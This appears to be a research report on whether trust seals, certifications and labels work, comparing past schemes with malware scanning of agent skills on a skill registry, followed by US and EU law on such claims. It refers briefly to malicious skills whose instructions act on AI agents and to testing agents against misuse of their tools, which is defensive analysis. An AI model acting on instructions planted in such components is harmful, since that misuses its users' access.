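The sites paid for their own certification. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and earned nothing from an applicant it turned away. Security seals cost between $84 and $2,388 a year, and most providers advertised them with customer testimonials reporting sales increases of 5 to 20 per cent. A customer who has bought a seal to increase sales will not tolerate losing it to a false alarm. Van Goethem and colleagues suggest that providers may therefore have tuned their scanners to avoid false alarms, which would make them miss more real flaws.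 Rahaman and colleagues see a similar incentive in payment-card scanning, where a strict service risks losing customers to a lenient one.

Outside supervision can counteract this, but it had not solved the problem by 2019. The payment-card council told Rahaman and colleagues that it routinely warns scanning companies or removes them from its approved list, and that it keeps changing its tests so that companies cannot prepare for them. All four approved services in the study still certified a flawed shop. Governments have also taken action against seal companies.

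BBBOnLine's experience suggests that it is hard to check large numbers of sites carefully. It reported only 631 privacy certificates in total on its website, and it had a backlog of applicants. It later closed the privacy programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. Its general reliability seal involved less scrutiny and had some fifty thousand members, which Edelman found somewhat less trustworthy than the sites holding the privacy seal.

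### Which causes carry over to agent registries?

On ClawHub, by contrast, OpenClaw itself pays to scan each new version of a skill. In mid-2026 it reported running its full set of checks on "thousands of published events every single day". OpenClaw loses no fee when a skill fails, so it lacks the most direct reason to be lenient. A registry may still have a weaker reason, since a larger catalogue attracts more users.

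Publishers on ClawHub also don't choose whether to be scanned. In June 2026, according to Xiong and Zhang, 95 per cent of its 65,175 listings had a usable result from all three scanners. This removes the kind of adverse selection that Edelman found, which depends on who applies. Where publishers do choose, the formula for the odds of harm after a clean result needs one more factor:

**odds of harm with an optional label = odds before × (share of harmful components submitted ÷ share of harmless components submitted) × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity**

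The factor in the first brackets is one when a registry scans everything, but it was much higher for TRUSTe. The odds that a site was untrustworthy were about 2.2 times as high among TRUSTe's members as among all the sites in the comparison. Unless TRUSTe's review favoured untrustworthy applicants, untrustworthy sites must have applied at least 2.2 times as often as trustworthy ones.

Self-selection on that scale would cancel the benefit of a fairly good scanner. A clean result from ClawHub's AI-based scanner multiplies the odds that a skill deserves a flag by 0.48. If its label were optional and harmful skills were 2.2 times as likely to be submitted, the odds that a labeled skill deserves a flag would be about 1.07 times those of the average skill. A registry that makes publishers apply for a badge should therefore expect to need a stricter check than one that scans everything.

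Attackers can still choose where to publish, even if a registry scans every listing. Applicants for a seal at least had to pay, whereas *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that in early 2026 ClawHub required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. By 5 February, investigators had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. When publishing is this easy, a registry with weak checks may attract more attackers than one with strong checks, and its base rate of malicious skills will rise even though every listing goes through the same scan.

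The problem of shallow checks also applies to agent components, though for a different reason. Most seal providers could examine only a website's public pages, whereas a registry's scanner receives the component's files. Even so, the scanners that Xiong and Zhang tested missed many of the skills that needed attention. Access to the files was not enough, because the scanner still had to predict what the instructions would lead an agent to do.

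ClawHub can also publish a skill despite a scanner's findings, much as the payment-card services did with BuggyCart. OpenClaw treats SkillSpector's findings as advice, so they do not block a skill on their own. ClawHub has a better justification, because many of those findings concern what a skill is able to do, not any wrongdoing. But a user who reads only the final label cannot tell whether ClawScan had good reason to discount them.

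Removal seems to be much more common than it was at TRUSTe. Of the listings that Xiong and Zhang recorded on 22 June, 1,601 (about 2.5 per cent) had disappeared by 14 July. They could not tell how many OpenClaw had removed and how many the publishers had withdrawn. OpenClaw describes penalties ranging from hiding a listing to banning an account. It also describes something like a grace period, in which a publisher whose record suggests abuse can receive an automatic warning with a deadline and may lose the account if a later check finds no improvement.

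Failure is easier to see on ClawHub than it was with website seals, because OpenClaw has separate labels for bad results and unfinished checks. People who have already installed a skill are worse off than those still deciding whether to install it. OpenClaw's moderation guide explains how publishers learn that a version has been blocked, but doesn't mention notifying existing users, who may keep running the skill after its listing is gone.

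Outsiders exposed the failures of website seals by comparing the seals with the sites themselves. Some of the material needed to do the same for ClawHub has become harder to get. During Xiong and Zhang's study, the public repository of ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible, and the registry stopped showing the text of user comments. The loss of the repository is one reason their human review covered so few skills. However, OpenClaw has released its scan results for 67,453 skills, and no seal provider is known to have done the same.

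## Have certified software and labelled products proved safer?

Formal certification requires far more evidence than the website seals did, and its record is somewhat better. Under Common Criteria, the main international scheme for evaluating the security of software and hardware, products that met stricter requirements had less severe vulnerabilities, but hardly fewer. Labels that rely on a maker's own statements have done worse when outsiders checked them. Of the two certificates that companies now obtain for their AI work, ISO/IEC 42001 covers a company's procedures and AIUC-1 covers a chosen agent. Neither gives a user much information about a particular skill, plugin or MCP server.

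### How Common Criteria works

A formal scheme has a written standard, accredited independent assessors, a defined scope for each assessment, and surveillance, meaning further checks after the certificate is issued. One example is Common Criteria, which is also the international standard ISO/IEC 15408.

1. The vendor writes a security target, which defines the product under evaluation and its security requirements. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), vendors can draw on protection profiles, which set common requirements for a type of product such as operating systems or databases.
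2. An accredited laboratory, which the vendor pays, checks the product and the vendor's development process against those requirements.
3. A national certification body issues the certificate on the basis of the laboratory's evaluation, and other member countries recognise it.
4. If the vendor later makes a minor change, it can obtain a maintenance update without repeating the whole evaluation. A significant change requires more formal evaluation.

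A certificate can carry an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7. A higher level means the laboratory looked harder for evidence that the listed security features work as described, not that more features are listed.

The certificate also depends on assumptions about how people will use the product. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) cites a version of Windows that reached level 4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile. It also describes a network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers could not connect a malicious device to its local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network connection. Both certificates could be accurate and still be of little use to a buyer whose network has hostile users. A certificate for an agent component would have the same gap if it assumed that the agent never reads text from strangers.

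### Known vulnerabilities in certified products

Janovsky and colleagues checked 5,356 certificates against the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known flaws. They found at least one vulnerability for 88 of the 1,631 active certificates (5 per cent) and for 274 of the 3,725 archived ones (7 per cent).

The true share of flawed products is almost certainly higher, because the researchers' software matched products to the database by name and found entries for only 684 certificates. Smartcards also make up about a third of all certificates, and their makers seldom report flaws to the database. More than half of the 684 matched certificates, 362, had a known vulnerability. That share is probably too high for certified products in general, because many products enter the database only when someone reports a flaw in them.

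About 41 per cent of the vulnerabilities were public before the product received its certificate. Some of these may be false matches, since a vendor can patch a product without changing the version number that the software compared. But the researchers also found a vendor that took three years after certification to fix three vulnerabilities that were already public when its product was certified.

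Products that underwent stricter evaluation tended to have less severe vulnerabilities. The correlation between assurance level and average severity was −0.28, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and zero would be no relationship. The same pattern held for six of the nine individual requirements the researchers examined, including independent testing, test coverage and vulnerability assessment. The correlation between assurance level and the number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

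This is the study's best evidence that certification helps, but vendors that seek a high certification level may be more careful to begin with, or may make simpler products. The study also had no group of similar uncertified products, so it cannot show whether certified products are safer. The researchers did compare the kinds of flaw in certified products with those in open-source software and found much the same mix, with buffer overflows (writing data beyond the memory set aside for it) and poorly checked input among the most common.

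Certificates seldom seem to end because of a flaw. Of 43 certificates that lasted less than a year, only two belonged to products with a known vulnerability, so Janovsky and colleagues suspect that vendors usually withdraw early for other reasons. They also read 25 maintenance updates issued after a vulnerability had appeared. According to several, the flaw lay outside the evaluated part of the product, but the public cannot see the report that contains the reasoning. One vendor appears to have left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the instructions so that users would keep it switched off.

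Outsiders usually cannot repeat an evaluation, because laboratories keep their methods and results confidential. Vendors also pay the laboratories that evaluate them, which creates the same conflict of interest that the companies selling website seals had.

### The ROCA flaw in certified chips

In October 2017, researchers announced that a code library from the chipmaker Infineon had been producing weak encryption keys on millions of devices, including Estonia's national identity cards. The flaw, known as ROCA, was in a function that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had certified.

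The keys were for RSA, a method of encryption and digital signature. A device chooses two large secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product, N. Anyone who can work out p and q from N can sign documents as the owner. Working them out should be practically impossible, provided the device chooses its primes at random.

Infineon's library took a shortcut to find primes faster. Bernstein and Lange (2017), in *Reconstructing ROCA*, explain how the shortcut could be exploited.

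1. The library chose only primes with a particular property. Divided by the product of all primes up to 701, each left a remainder that was a power of 65,537.
2. This left a visible pattern in the public keys. When N is divided by 11, a properly made key can leave any of ten remainders, from 1 to 10. Infineon's keys always left 1 or 10. Divided by 37, they left one of three remainders instead of any of 36.
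3. Mathematicians already had fast methods for finding a prime factor of N from its remainder on division by a sufficiently large number. For a 2,048-bit key, that number needs to be about 512 bits long.
4. An attacker could therefore choose a suitable divisor and try each remainder that the shortcut allowed. Ansper (2017), in slides on the Estonian case, puts the number of candidates at 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, and the total work at about 140 years on a single processor core. Thousands of cores working together would need only weeks.

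The faulty code was within the scope of the evaluation. The certificates for two of the chips name the library and its version, and Infineon said the certification process had found no mathematical weakness in the function. The evaluation methods were at fault, since dividing a sample of the chip's public keys by 11 would have exposed the pattern. A paper published in August 2016 had already shown that Infineon's keys were visibly non-random.

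Secrecy probably contributed. Bernstein and Lange write that Infineon's algorithm seems never to have had public review. They quote the flaw's discoverers, who complained that certification gives extra credit to products whose designs are hard for attackers to obtain. After the discoverers released some details, Bernstein and Lange worked out the main ideas of the attack within a day.

The certificates also gave little help in finding the affected products. In June 2017 a notice to EU governments named two vulnerable card products. Estonia's cards used the same library on a different certified chip. According to Janovsky and colleagues, its government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before elections in which people could vote online with those cards. The researchers' software later linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those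 16.

*Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards* (Bernstein, Chang and colleagues, 2013) describes a failure similar to ROCA. The researchers broke 184 keys from Taiwanese identity cards advertised as certified under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment. Each key is built from two primes that should be random, but 46 of the broken keys shared the same prime, which is almost all zeros in binary. The 184 keys were fewer than one in 10,000 of those examined, so an evaluator who tested a few cards might have seen nothing wrong. When the researchers reported the repeated primes, the authorities replaced only the cards that shared them. Other cards with the same faulty generator stayed in use, and the researchers later broke some of their keys too.

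### Certified parts in larger products

A certified part can become unsafe when built into another product. Janovsky and colleagues describe a certified smartcard, Athena IDProtect, that contained a separately certified set of cryptographic functions. The documentation for these functions accurately described a secure version of each and a fast version without protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use. The card's developers probably used the fast version by mistake, and other researchers found that they could recover secret keys by timing the card's operations.

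Common Criteria handles such cases through composite evaluation, in which the laboratory usually evaluates the underlying platform first, then the application that runs on it. Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of trust*, report that German and Dutch authorities require a new evaluation of the oldest certificate in such a chain every 18 months. Among the 5,394 certified products they studied, 62 per cent of smartcards reuse parts or evaluation results from another certified product. About a dozen certified components each support at least a tenth of all certified products, so an undiscovered flaw in one of them can undermine hundreds of certificates.

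The parts of a plugin depend on one another in similar ways, and also on an agent and a language model that other companies update. Certifying each part separately would not show that the combination is safe.

### Energy Star and the petrol-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is a US government label for products that use less energy than comparable models. In 2009 and 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up four fake manufacturers and sought the label for 20 products that did not exist. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that the programme approved 15, rejected two and had not answered the other three applications when the investigation ended.

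Energy Star approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. A computer monitor won approval within 30 minutes. The programme also approved a heat pump that claimed to be more efficient than any certified product on its website. Real companies then asked to buy products from two of the fake firms because those firms were on the list of Energy Star partners.

Energy Star mostly took manufacturers' figures on trust and required independent verification for only four of the 20 products. That check worked in two cases, where Energy Star had chosen the testing firm. In a third, GAO bypassed it by declaring that an air cleaner met a safety standard.

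GAO designed its products to meet the requirements on paper, and it did not examine the tests that the programme and rival manufacturers ran on goods already in shops. The investigation therefore shows how easily a dishonest firm could get the label, but not how many real products with the label fell short.

### App privacy labels

Apple and Google rely on developers to fill in their apps' privacy labels truthfully, just as a skill's list of permissions depends on its publisher. *Lalaine* (2022) compared the labels of 5,102 iOS apps with the data the apps sent. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) and *PrivPRISM* (2026) report the results of that audit and three others.

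| What the researchers compared | Apps | Share with a mismatch | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| iOS label and the app's behaviour | 5,102 | 67% | *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* |
| Android label and the app's data practices | Nearly 5,000 | 81% | *PrivPRISM* |
| Android label and the app's privacy policy | 40 popular apps | Almost 80% | *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* |
| iOS and Android labels for the same app | Over 100,000 | 60% | *PrivPRISM* |

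The first two rows are the most useful because they test labels against what apps do. A conflict between a label and a privacy policy shows only that at least one of them is wrong or incomplete. Apps may also behave differently on iOS and Android, which could explain part of the result in the last row.

A mismatch can be an honest mistake. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) cites research on Google's labels that found developers declaring too much as well as too little, and interviews with developers suggest that many misunderstand the forms. Unit 42 likewise attributed most of the mismatches it found in skills to developers' oversights. Such mistakes can mislead users who rely on the label as much as deliberate false statements can.

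Developers also have a commercial reason to leave things out of their labels. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites a study showing that demand for an app falls when its label discloses that it collects sensitive information. If nobody checks the labels, an honest developer loses users to a rival that collects the same data and doesn't admit it. The paper also cites an analysis of 1,759 iOS apps. Of the apps that claimed to collect no data, 80 per cent contained at least one tracker library (ready-made code for following users' activity). An app can contain this code without using it, but Apple could have checked for it automatically and asked the developer to explain.

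### Security labels for connected devices

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency introduced a four-level label for connected devices in 2020. The lower two levels rely largely on the manufacturer's declarations about matters such as default passwords, software updates and secure design. Level three adds a laboratory search of the device's software for known weaknesses, and level four adds laboratory attempts to break into the device. The label therefore shows a buyer how much checking took place, which ClawHub's risk levels do not.

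The troubled start of the US Cyber Trust Mark, a single badge, shows how much a label depends on the organisations behind it. The White House (2025) launched the mark in January 2025, after the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had conditionally approved 11 companies to administer it, with the testing company UL Solutions in the lead. One administrator, CTIA Certification, withdrew that August, according to an FCC notice. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Picks ioXt Alliance to Head Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) reports that UL Solutions withdrew in December, after the FCC's chairman had investigated the company's connections to China.

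On 13 April 2026 the FCC chose an industry group, the ioXt Alliance, as the new lead, but the programme's implementation still had to be finalised (FCC, 2026). More than a year after the launch, there was therefore no record from which to judge whether devices that carry the mark are safer.

### When labels improve products

A label can improve products if applicants must fix faults to get it. The payment-card scans worked this way to some extent. Every service that Rahaman and colleagues tried certified a shop that still had flaws, but the strictest one required many more repairs beforehand than the most lenient did.

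The Environmental Protection Agency, which runs Energy Star with the Department of Energy, introduced third-party certification for products from January 2011. This was the kind of check that had stopped GAO's fake products. In a follow-up review, GAO found that the two agencies had also expanded testing of products that already had the label. This is good evidence that the process improved, but the review did not measure whether the products became more efficient.

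Energy Star reported that it saved Americans more than $19 billion in utility costs in 2008. Even if the figure is right, it does not separate the effect of the label from that of tax credits, rebates and improvements that manufacturers would have made anyway.

A study of 1,759 apps before and after Apple introduced privacy labels concluded that the apps' use of data had not changed. Developers had to state how their apps used data, but the process did not require them to collect less.

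In the schemes with better results, someone other than the seller took the measurements, and only products that met the requirement got the label. A registry could apply both conditions to agent components, but even a strict component test will go out of date faster than an energy-use test, because attackers can rewrite a skill far more quickly than a manufacturer can redesign a refrigerator.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

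ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures that an organisation uses to govern its AI. The certificate applies to the management system. UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (1 July 2026) state that certification "does not imply continued conformity or certification of any specific AI system". They also bar customers from advertising a certificate in a way that implies that UL Solutions has certified or endorsed the AI system itself.

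The auditors mainly examine documents and interview people. According to the *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, another certifier, an audit visit usually lasts two days. The auditor reviews the organisation's aims with senior managers, then looks at how it assesses risks, selects controls and manages AI systems over their lifetime. UL Solutions may also ask for records of how a company developed and validated its models. An auditor can therefore confirm, without inspecting any plugins, that a company has a procedure for reviewing them.

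A certificate from UL Solutions typically lasts three years, with surveillance at least once a year. The certified company must report material changes, including changes to its models, data and important suppliers, before deploying them, or the certificate becomes invalid. Bodies that audit AI management systems have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for their competence and consistency (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*).

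### What AIUC-1 certifies

AIUC-1 is closer to a product certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* explains that the certification has more than 50 requirements in six areas, including security, reliability and privacy. AIUC tests the agent, while an audit firm collects evidence and writes the report.

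The audit takes place once a year, with technical tests every quarter. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, outside experts must check at least every three months whether the agent's tool calls can carry out unauthorised actions or reach restricted information. Other requirements concern the company more than the agent. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from the British certification company BSI, describes BSI's part as an audit of the organisation's governance, policies and controls.

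The vendor decides which agent to submit. Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, says that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent" and that the vendor can also choose which tools, data flows and settings the assessment covers. He advises buyers to check those details and the model version, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

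A provider with ten AI agents may have submitted only one for AIUC-1 certification, but it would be easy to read the certificate as covering them all. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that plans to recognise AIUC-1 in its public registry, says the mark will help companies judge "the trustworthiness of a provider's AI agents".

AIUC also combines roles that other schemes keep separate. It wrote the requirements, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser compares this with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took their fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified unsafe agents. This gives AIUC an incentive to be strict that the sellers of website seals lacked, but only for agents it insures and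 losses its policies cover. If a malicious plugin steals a user's password, the user may have no claim under the vendor's policy.

| Scheme | What it assesses | Main evidence | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | One product in a fixed configuration | Laboratory evaluation of the product and its development | Before certification, then after significant changes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's system for managing AI | Interviews, policies and records | Typically every three years, with surveillance at least yearly |
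| AIUC-1 | An agent that the vendor selects, and the controls around it | Technical tests and an audit | Yearly audit, quarterly tests |
| Anthropic's plugin directory | One version of one plugin | Rule checks and a security scan | Every new version |

Of these four, only Anthropic's directory includes routine checks of the kind of component that users add to an agent, and these checks are much lighter than a laboratory evaluation. NVIDIA's "verified" label for its own skills also applies to a particular component.

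### Why a certified company does not make a certified component

A company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can be accurate without showing that anyone has examined a particular skill the company publishes. Suppose the company publishes a skill for managing invoices. The team that wrote it may be outside the part of the company that the certificate covers. If the certificate does cover the team, the auditor may have read the company's review procedure and looked only at records for other products. The team may have written the skill after the last audit, or the skill may fetch its instructions from a supplier's server each time it runs.

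An AIUC-1 certificate leaves a different gap, because the testers examine an agent with a certain set of tools. If a customer later adds a skill from a public registry, the agent can receive instructions that were not part of the test. The results may show that the agent resists some kinds of malicious instruction, but they do not make the new skill safer.

A company certificate can still be informative about who is behind a component. People who upload malicious skills by the hundred are unlikely to have been through an audit of their management procedures. For deliberate attacks, the certificate therefore probably meets Edelman's condition for raising a user's trust, unless an attacker takes over a certified company's account. It is less clear that the certificate meets this condition for mistakes, since the ROCA flaw came from an established manufacturer with certified products.

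It would be impractical for a registry to certify every component as thoroughly as Common Criteria does. An evaluation can take months or years and often costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The scheme has certified roughly 200 products a year over its history, whereas ClawHub alone has tens of thousands of skills. A registry could still examine more closely the few components that many users or other components depend on. Even then, each certificate would cover only the version the assessor examined, and the publisher could replace that version the next day.

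## What does the law require of someone who makes these claims?

In the United States, anyone who makes a factual claim about a product must already have evidence for it, and that evidence must support every meaning a reasonable buyer could take from the words. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, has applied this rule to two sellers of website seals and to several sellers of AI and security products. The European Union bans displaying a trust mark without permission, and from December 2027 most software sold there will need a CE mark. Neither US nor EU law clearly penalises a label issuer that honestly reports a clean result from a weak scanner. The legal risk is greater for an issuer that skips a check it has promised, quotes an accuracy figure it has not tested or uses a word as broad as "safe".

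### How US law reads a claim

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their decision. The FTC does not have to show that the seller meant to mislead anyone. The seller must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A company that advertises a claim before testing it has therefore broken the rule, even if the tests later support the claim.

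Ambiguous words are a particular problem for labels. IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, advertised "zero gender or racial bias" without defining bias. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chairman, wrote that the company had left consumers to work out the meaning and therefore had to support every reasonable interpretation. One was that the software made errors equally often for each sex and race, which it did not. The FTC published his statement with its *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024).

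"Verified" is just as ambiguous, since a user could reasonably take it to mean that the issuer has confirmed the publisher's identity, that a scanner found nothing, or that a person has read the code. If Ferguson's reasoning carries over to agent components, an issuer that does not specify a meaning needs evidence for all three claims.

### Checks that ControlScan and TRUSTe did not make

ControlScan began selling privacy and security seals to websites in about October 2005. Visitors could click on a seal to read what the company said it had verified. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief*, ControlScan had in many instances done "little or no verification" for four of its five seals.

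| Seal | What ControlScan told visitors | What lay behind the seal in many instances |
|---|---|---|
| Business Background Reviewed | "You can shop in confidence knowing your personal information is safe" | A check of the company's address, ownership and domain registration |
| Privacy Protected | ControlScan had reviewed the site's privacy statement and practices | The site had posted a privacy policy; ControlScan had not reviewed its practices |
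| Privacy Reviewed | ControlScan reviewed the site's privacy policy | The site had failed to qualify for Privacy Protected because it had posted no policy |
| Registered Member | The site was working towards the payment-card security standards | A scan had found an actual or potential severe flaw, and ControlScan did not check whether the site was fixing it |

All five seals also showed the current date, usually beside the word "verified". ControlScan updated the date every day, but it scanned sites only weekly for two of the seals and often did no further review for the other three. A registry would risk the same charge if it printed today's date beside "Pass" when its last scan was a month old.

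The FTC objected to the date stamp on the fifth seal, Verified Secure, but not to the weekly scan behind it, and the settlement let websites keep displaying the seal. The complaint did not address how many flaws the scan missed. The case is therefore good evidence that an issuer must do the checks it describes, but it sets no minimum for how well they must work.

ControlScan settled in 2010 without admitting the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* bars ControlScan from misrepresenting what anyone has verified about a company's privacy or security, or how often they have checked. According to the FTC's announcement, a $750,000 judgment was suspended because ControlScan could not pay, and its founder gave up $102,000.

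The TRUSTe case, which the FTC announced in 2014, concerned a promise in the company's programme rules rather than the seal itself. The rules required every member to be recertified each year. The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that TRUSTe skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe's chief executive replied that the missed reviews involved customers with multi-year contracts, and that the company had reviewed "the vast majority" of them every other year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*. TRUSTe also said it had missed fewer than 10 per cent of its recertifications, according to *Seal Program TRUSTe Settles FTC Charges* by the law firm Winston & Strawn.

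Even by TRUSTe's own account, its promise of an annual review was untrue for some members. A registry that promises daily scans in its documentation makes a similar commitment, although few users may read that documentation.

The FTC also objected to text that TRUSTe had written for its members' privacy policies, describing TRUSTe as a non-profit organisation. TRUSTe became a for-profit company in July 2008 but kept recertifying some members that still displayed the text. The FTC treated supplying the text and renewing those members as giving others the means to deceive. A registry that gives publishers a "verified" badge for their own websites could face the same objection if it renews a publisher whose badge it knows is out of date.

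TRUSTe paid $200,000 and admitted no wrongdoing. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of March 2015 bars it until at least 2035 from misrepresenting the steps it takes to certify a company or how often it takes them. Edelman had found that the sites TRUSTe certified were worse than average, but the FTC did not charge TRUSTe with this, so an issuer can satisfy this order with a label that tells users little.

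### Claims about accuracy

The FTC asks for more when a company claims that its product performs well. Its cases against Workado, Evolv and IntelliVision all concern products that separate dangerous or artificial things from ordinary ones, much as a skill scanner does. The main sources are the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) on Workado, the FTC's announcement on Evolv, and the IntelliVision notice with Ferguson's statement.

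| Company and product | Claim | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Workado, a detector of AI-written text | More than 98% accuracy on all types of AI-written text | About 53% accuracy on AI-written text that was not academic |
| Evolv, walk-through security scanners | Detects all weapons, ignores harmless items and cuts labour costs by 70% | Scanners missed weapons and flagged laptops, binders and water bottles |
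| IntelliVision, facial recognition | One of the highest accuracy rates; training on millions of faces; photos and videos cannot fool it | Not among the top hundred algorithms in US government tests; training on 100,000 faces; too little evidence on photos and videos |

Workado's detector was trained to classify academic writing, but its customers submitted marketing text. A scanner vendor could easily make the same mistake. For example, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, running on the model DeepSeek-V4, did far worse on one collection of real registry skills than on a benchmark. Advertising the benchmark figure as the detection rate for skills in general would be hard to distinguish from what Workado did.

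The FTC's proposed Workado order, *Decision and Order* (2025), requires evidence produced objectively by qualified people, using methods their profession accepts as reliable. Workado must keep its test data and records of how many items fell into each class, how it kept training material out of the test, and why the data suited the product's expected use. It must also keep any evidence that contradicts its claims. Records like these would expose many of the weaknesses found in skill-scanner benchmarks, such as duplicated attacks and an unrealistic share of malicious skills.

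The FTC's notice on the proposed order also mentioned a duty to publish a statement of the evidence behind each claim. That duty is not in the FTC's list of requirements in the final order, which the Commission approved on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm FKKS's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. A regulator can therefore demand records of a product's tests even if customers never see them.

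Evolv's case shows why a detection rate should be reported with a false alarm rate. In October 2022, its scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. The school made the scanner more sensitive, and false alarms rose to 50 per cent. A court order entered in December 2024, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), requires evidence for claims about detection, false alarms and test results. Evolv also had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

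That order covers claims made through a product name, an endorsement or a picture, so it would apply to a badge as well as to a sentence in an advertisement. According to the digital rights group EFF, the FTC's complaint also said that calling the product a "weapons detection" system instead of a metal detector was "solely a marketing distinction".

The FTC's *Decision and Order* in that case requires IntelliVision to keep a record of each test's date, results and method, the number of images and people in it, and anything that calls the results into question. The FTC has since made the order final.

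The FTC continued to take action over claims about AI products in 2026. In August, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. It had accused them of falsely claiming to offer an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening".

These companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The orders bind only the companies they name, but others can use them as a guide to what the FTC considers adequate evidence.

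### Seals that do not state their basis

The FTC's most detailed guidance on seals covers only environmental claims. Under section 260.6 of title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Certifications and seals of approval*, it is deceptive to misrepresent that an independent third party has endorsed or certified a product. The section also deals with seals that are genuine but vague.

1. A seal that does not clearly state its basis is likely to suggest that the product is good for the environment in general. The trade publication CleanLink gives this reading in *Federal Trade Commission Issues Revised "Green Guides"*.
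2. A general claim has many reasonable meanings, such as less pollution, less waste or lower energy use.
3. According to the FTC's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims*, it is "highly unlikely" that a seller can support all of them.
4. The seller should therefore add clear and prominent words that limit the seal to benefits it can prove.

A seller that displays someone else's seal must still have evidence for what the seal conveys. When a certification covers too many attributes to list, the FTC's guides suggest adding a statement that nearly all products affect the environment and a link to the attributes assessed. The FTC's *Guides for Use of Environmental Marketing Claims*, an earlier notice proposing the revised guides, cited a consumer study suggesting that qualifying words could focus people on specific benefits.

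This reasoning fits "safe" well. The word could mean that a component contains no known malware, that it has no serious flaws, or that an agent can use it without harm, and no scanner can establish all three. "Verified" is narrower but has the same problem if the issuer does not say what it verified. Most people misunderstood the browser padlock, which supports the comparison. Ferguson applied similar logic outside environmental advertising in his statement on "bias".

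But no FTC rule extends section 260.6 to software security, and the consumer research behind it concerned environmental claims. The *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012) are also advisory, so the FTC would still have to prove that a particular label was deceptive. They remained in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026, but Greenbaum (2026) reported in *It Isn't Easy Being Green* that a review launched in 2022 had stalled.

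In late 2026 the FTC took a narrower view of vague claims when it supported oil companies that the District of Columbia had sued over their advertising. The FTC's *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission as Amicus Curiae* argues that advertisements about corporate reputation and sustainability were "puffery", meaning praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. It also argues that the District had to show that the statements mattered to consumers, rather than presume it.

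Calling "safe" puffery is a weak defence when the word appears beside a particular component as the result of a check. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2023), a US appeals court held that "malicious" and "threat", which a security company had used to label a competitor's programs, were closer to statements of fact than to opinion, partly because they came from a security company. The ruling concerned advertising between competitors, and the words were accusations rather than praise, but it suggests that a court could treat a scanner's "safe" as a factual claim. It also suggests that publishers may have a remedy when a scanner wrongly flags their components.

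### What a disclaimer can do

A disclaimer can narrow a claim but cannot correct a false one. The FTC judges an advertisement by the overall impression it leaves, so qualifying words have to be clear and close to the claim. In its brief on the oil companies, the FTC defended product-specific "cleaner" and "greener" claims because the companies had qualified them appropriately.

"No known malware found by two scanners on 3 December" is a qualified claim in this sense. "Safe", with a link to terms stating that the issuer guarantees nothing, is a broad claim that its own terms contradict. OpenClaw's warning that a clean scan does not make a skill safe is accurate, but it would carry more legal weight beside the "Pass" label than in an announcement. The experiments on disclaimers give little reason to think that users will look for one.

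Open-source licences usually provide software "as is", which can limit what a user may claim from the developer. This term does not stop the FTC from acting against a deceptive badge, because the FTC is not a party to the licence.

### Trust marks and CE marking in the European Union

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lists practices that are always unfair to consumers. One is displaying a trust mark or quality mark without the necessary authorisation. Another is falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved a product. Copying an "Anthropic Verified" badge onto an unreviewed plugin would be an obvious example, at least if the publisher was acting as a business and the audience included consumers.

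These bans stop traders from using a mark without its issuer's permission, but they set no standard for the issuer's checks. A registry that designs its own badge can therefore display it without anyone's permission. Displaying the badge could still break the directive's general ban on misleading practices, and national authorities can demand evidence for a trader's factual claims.

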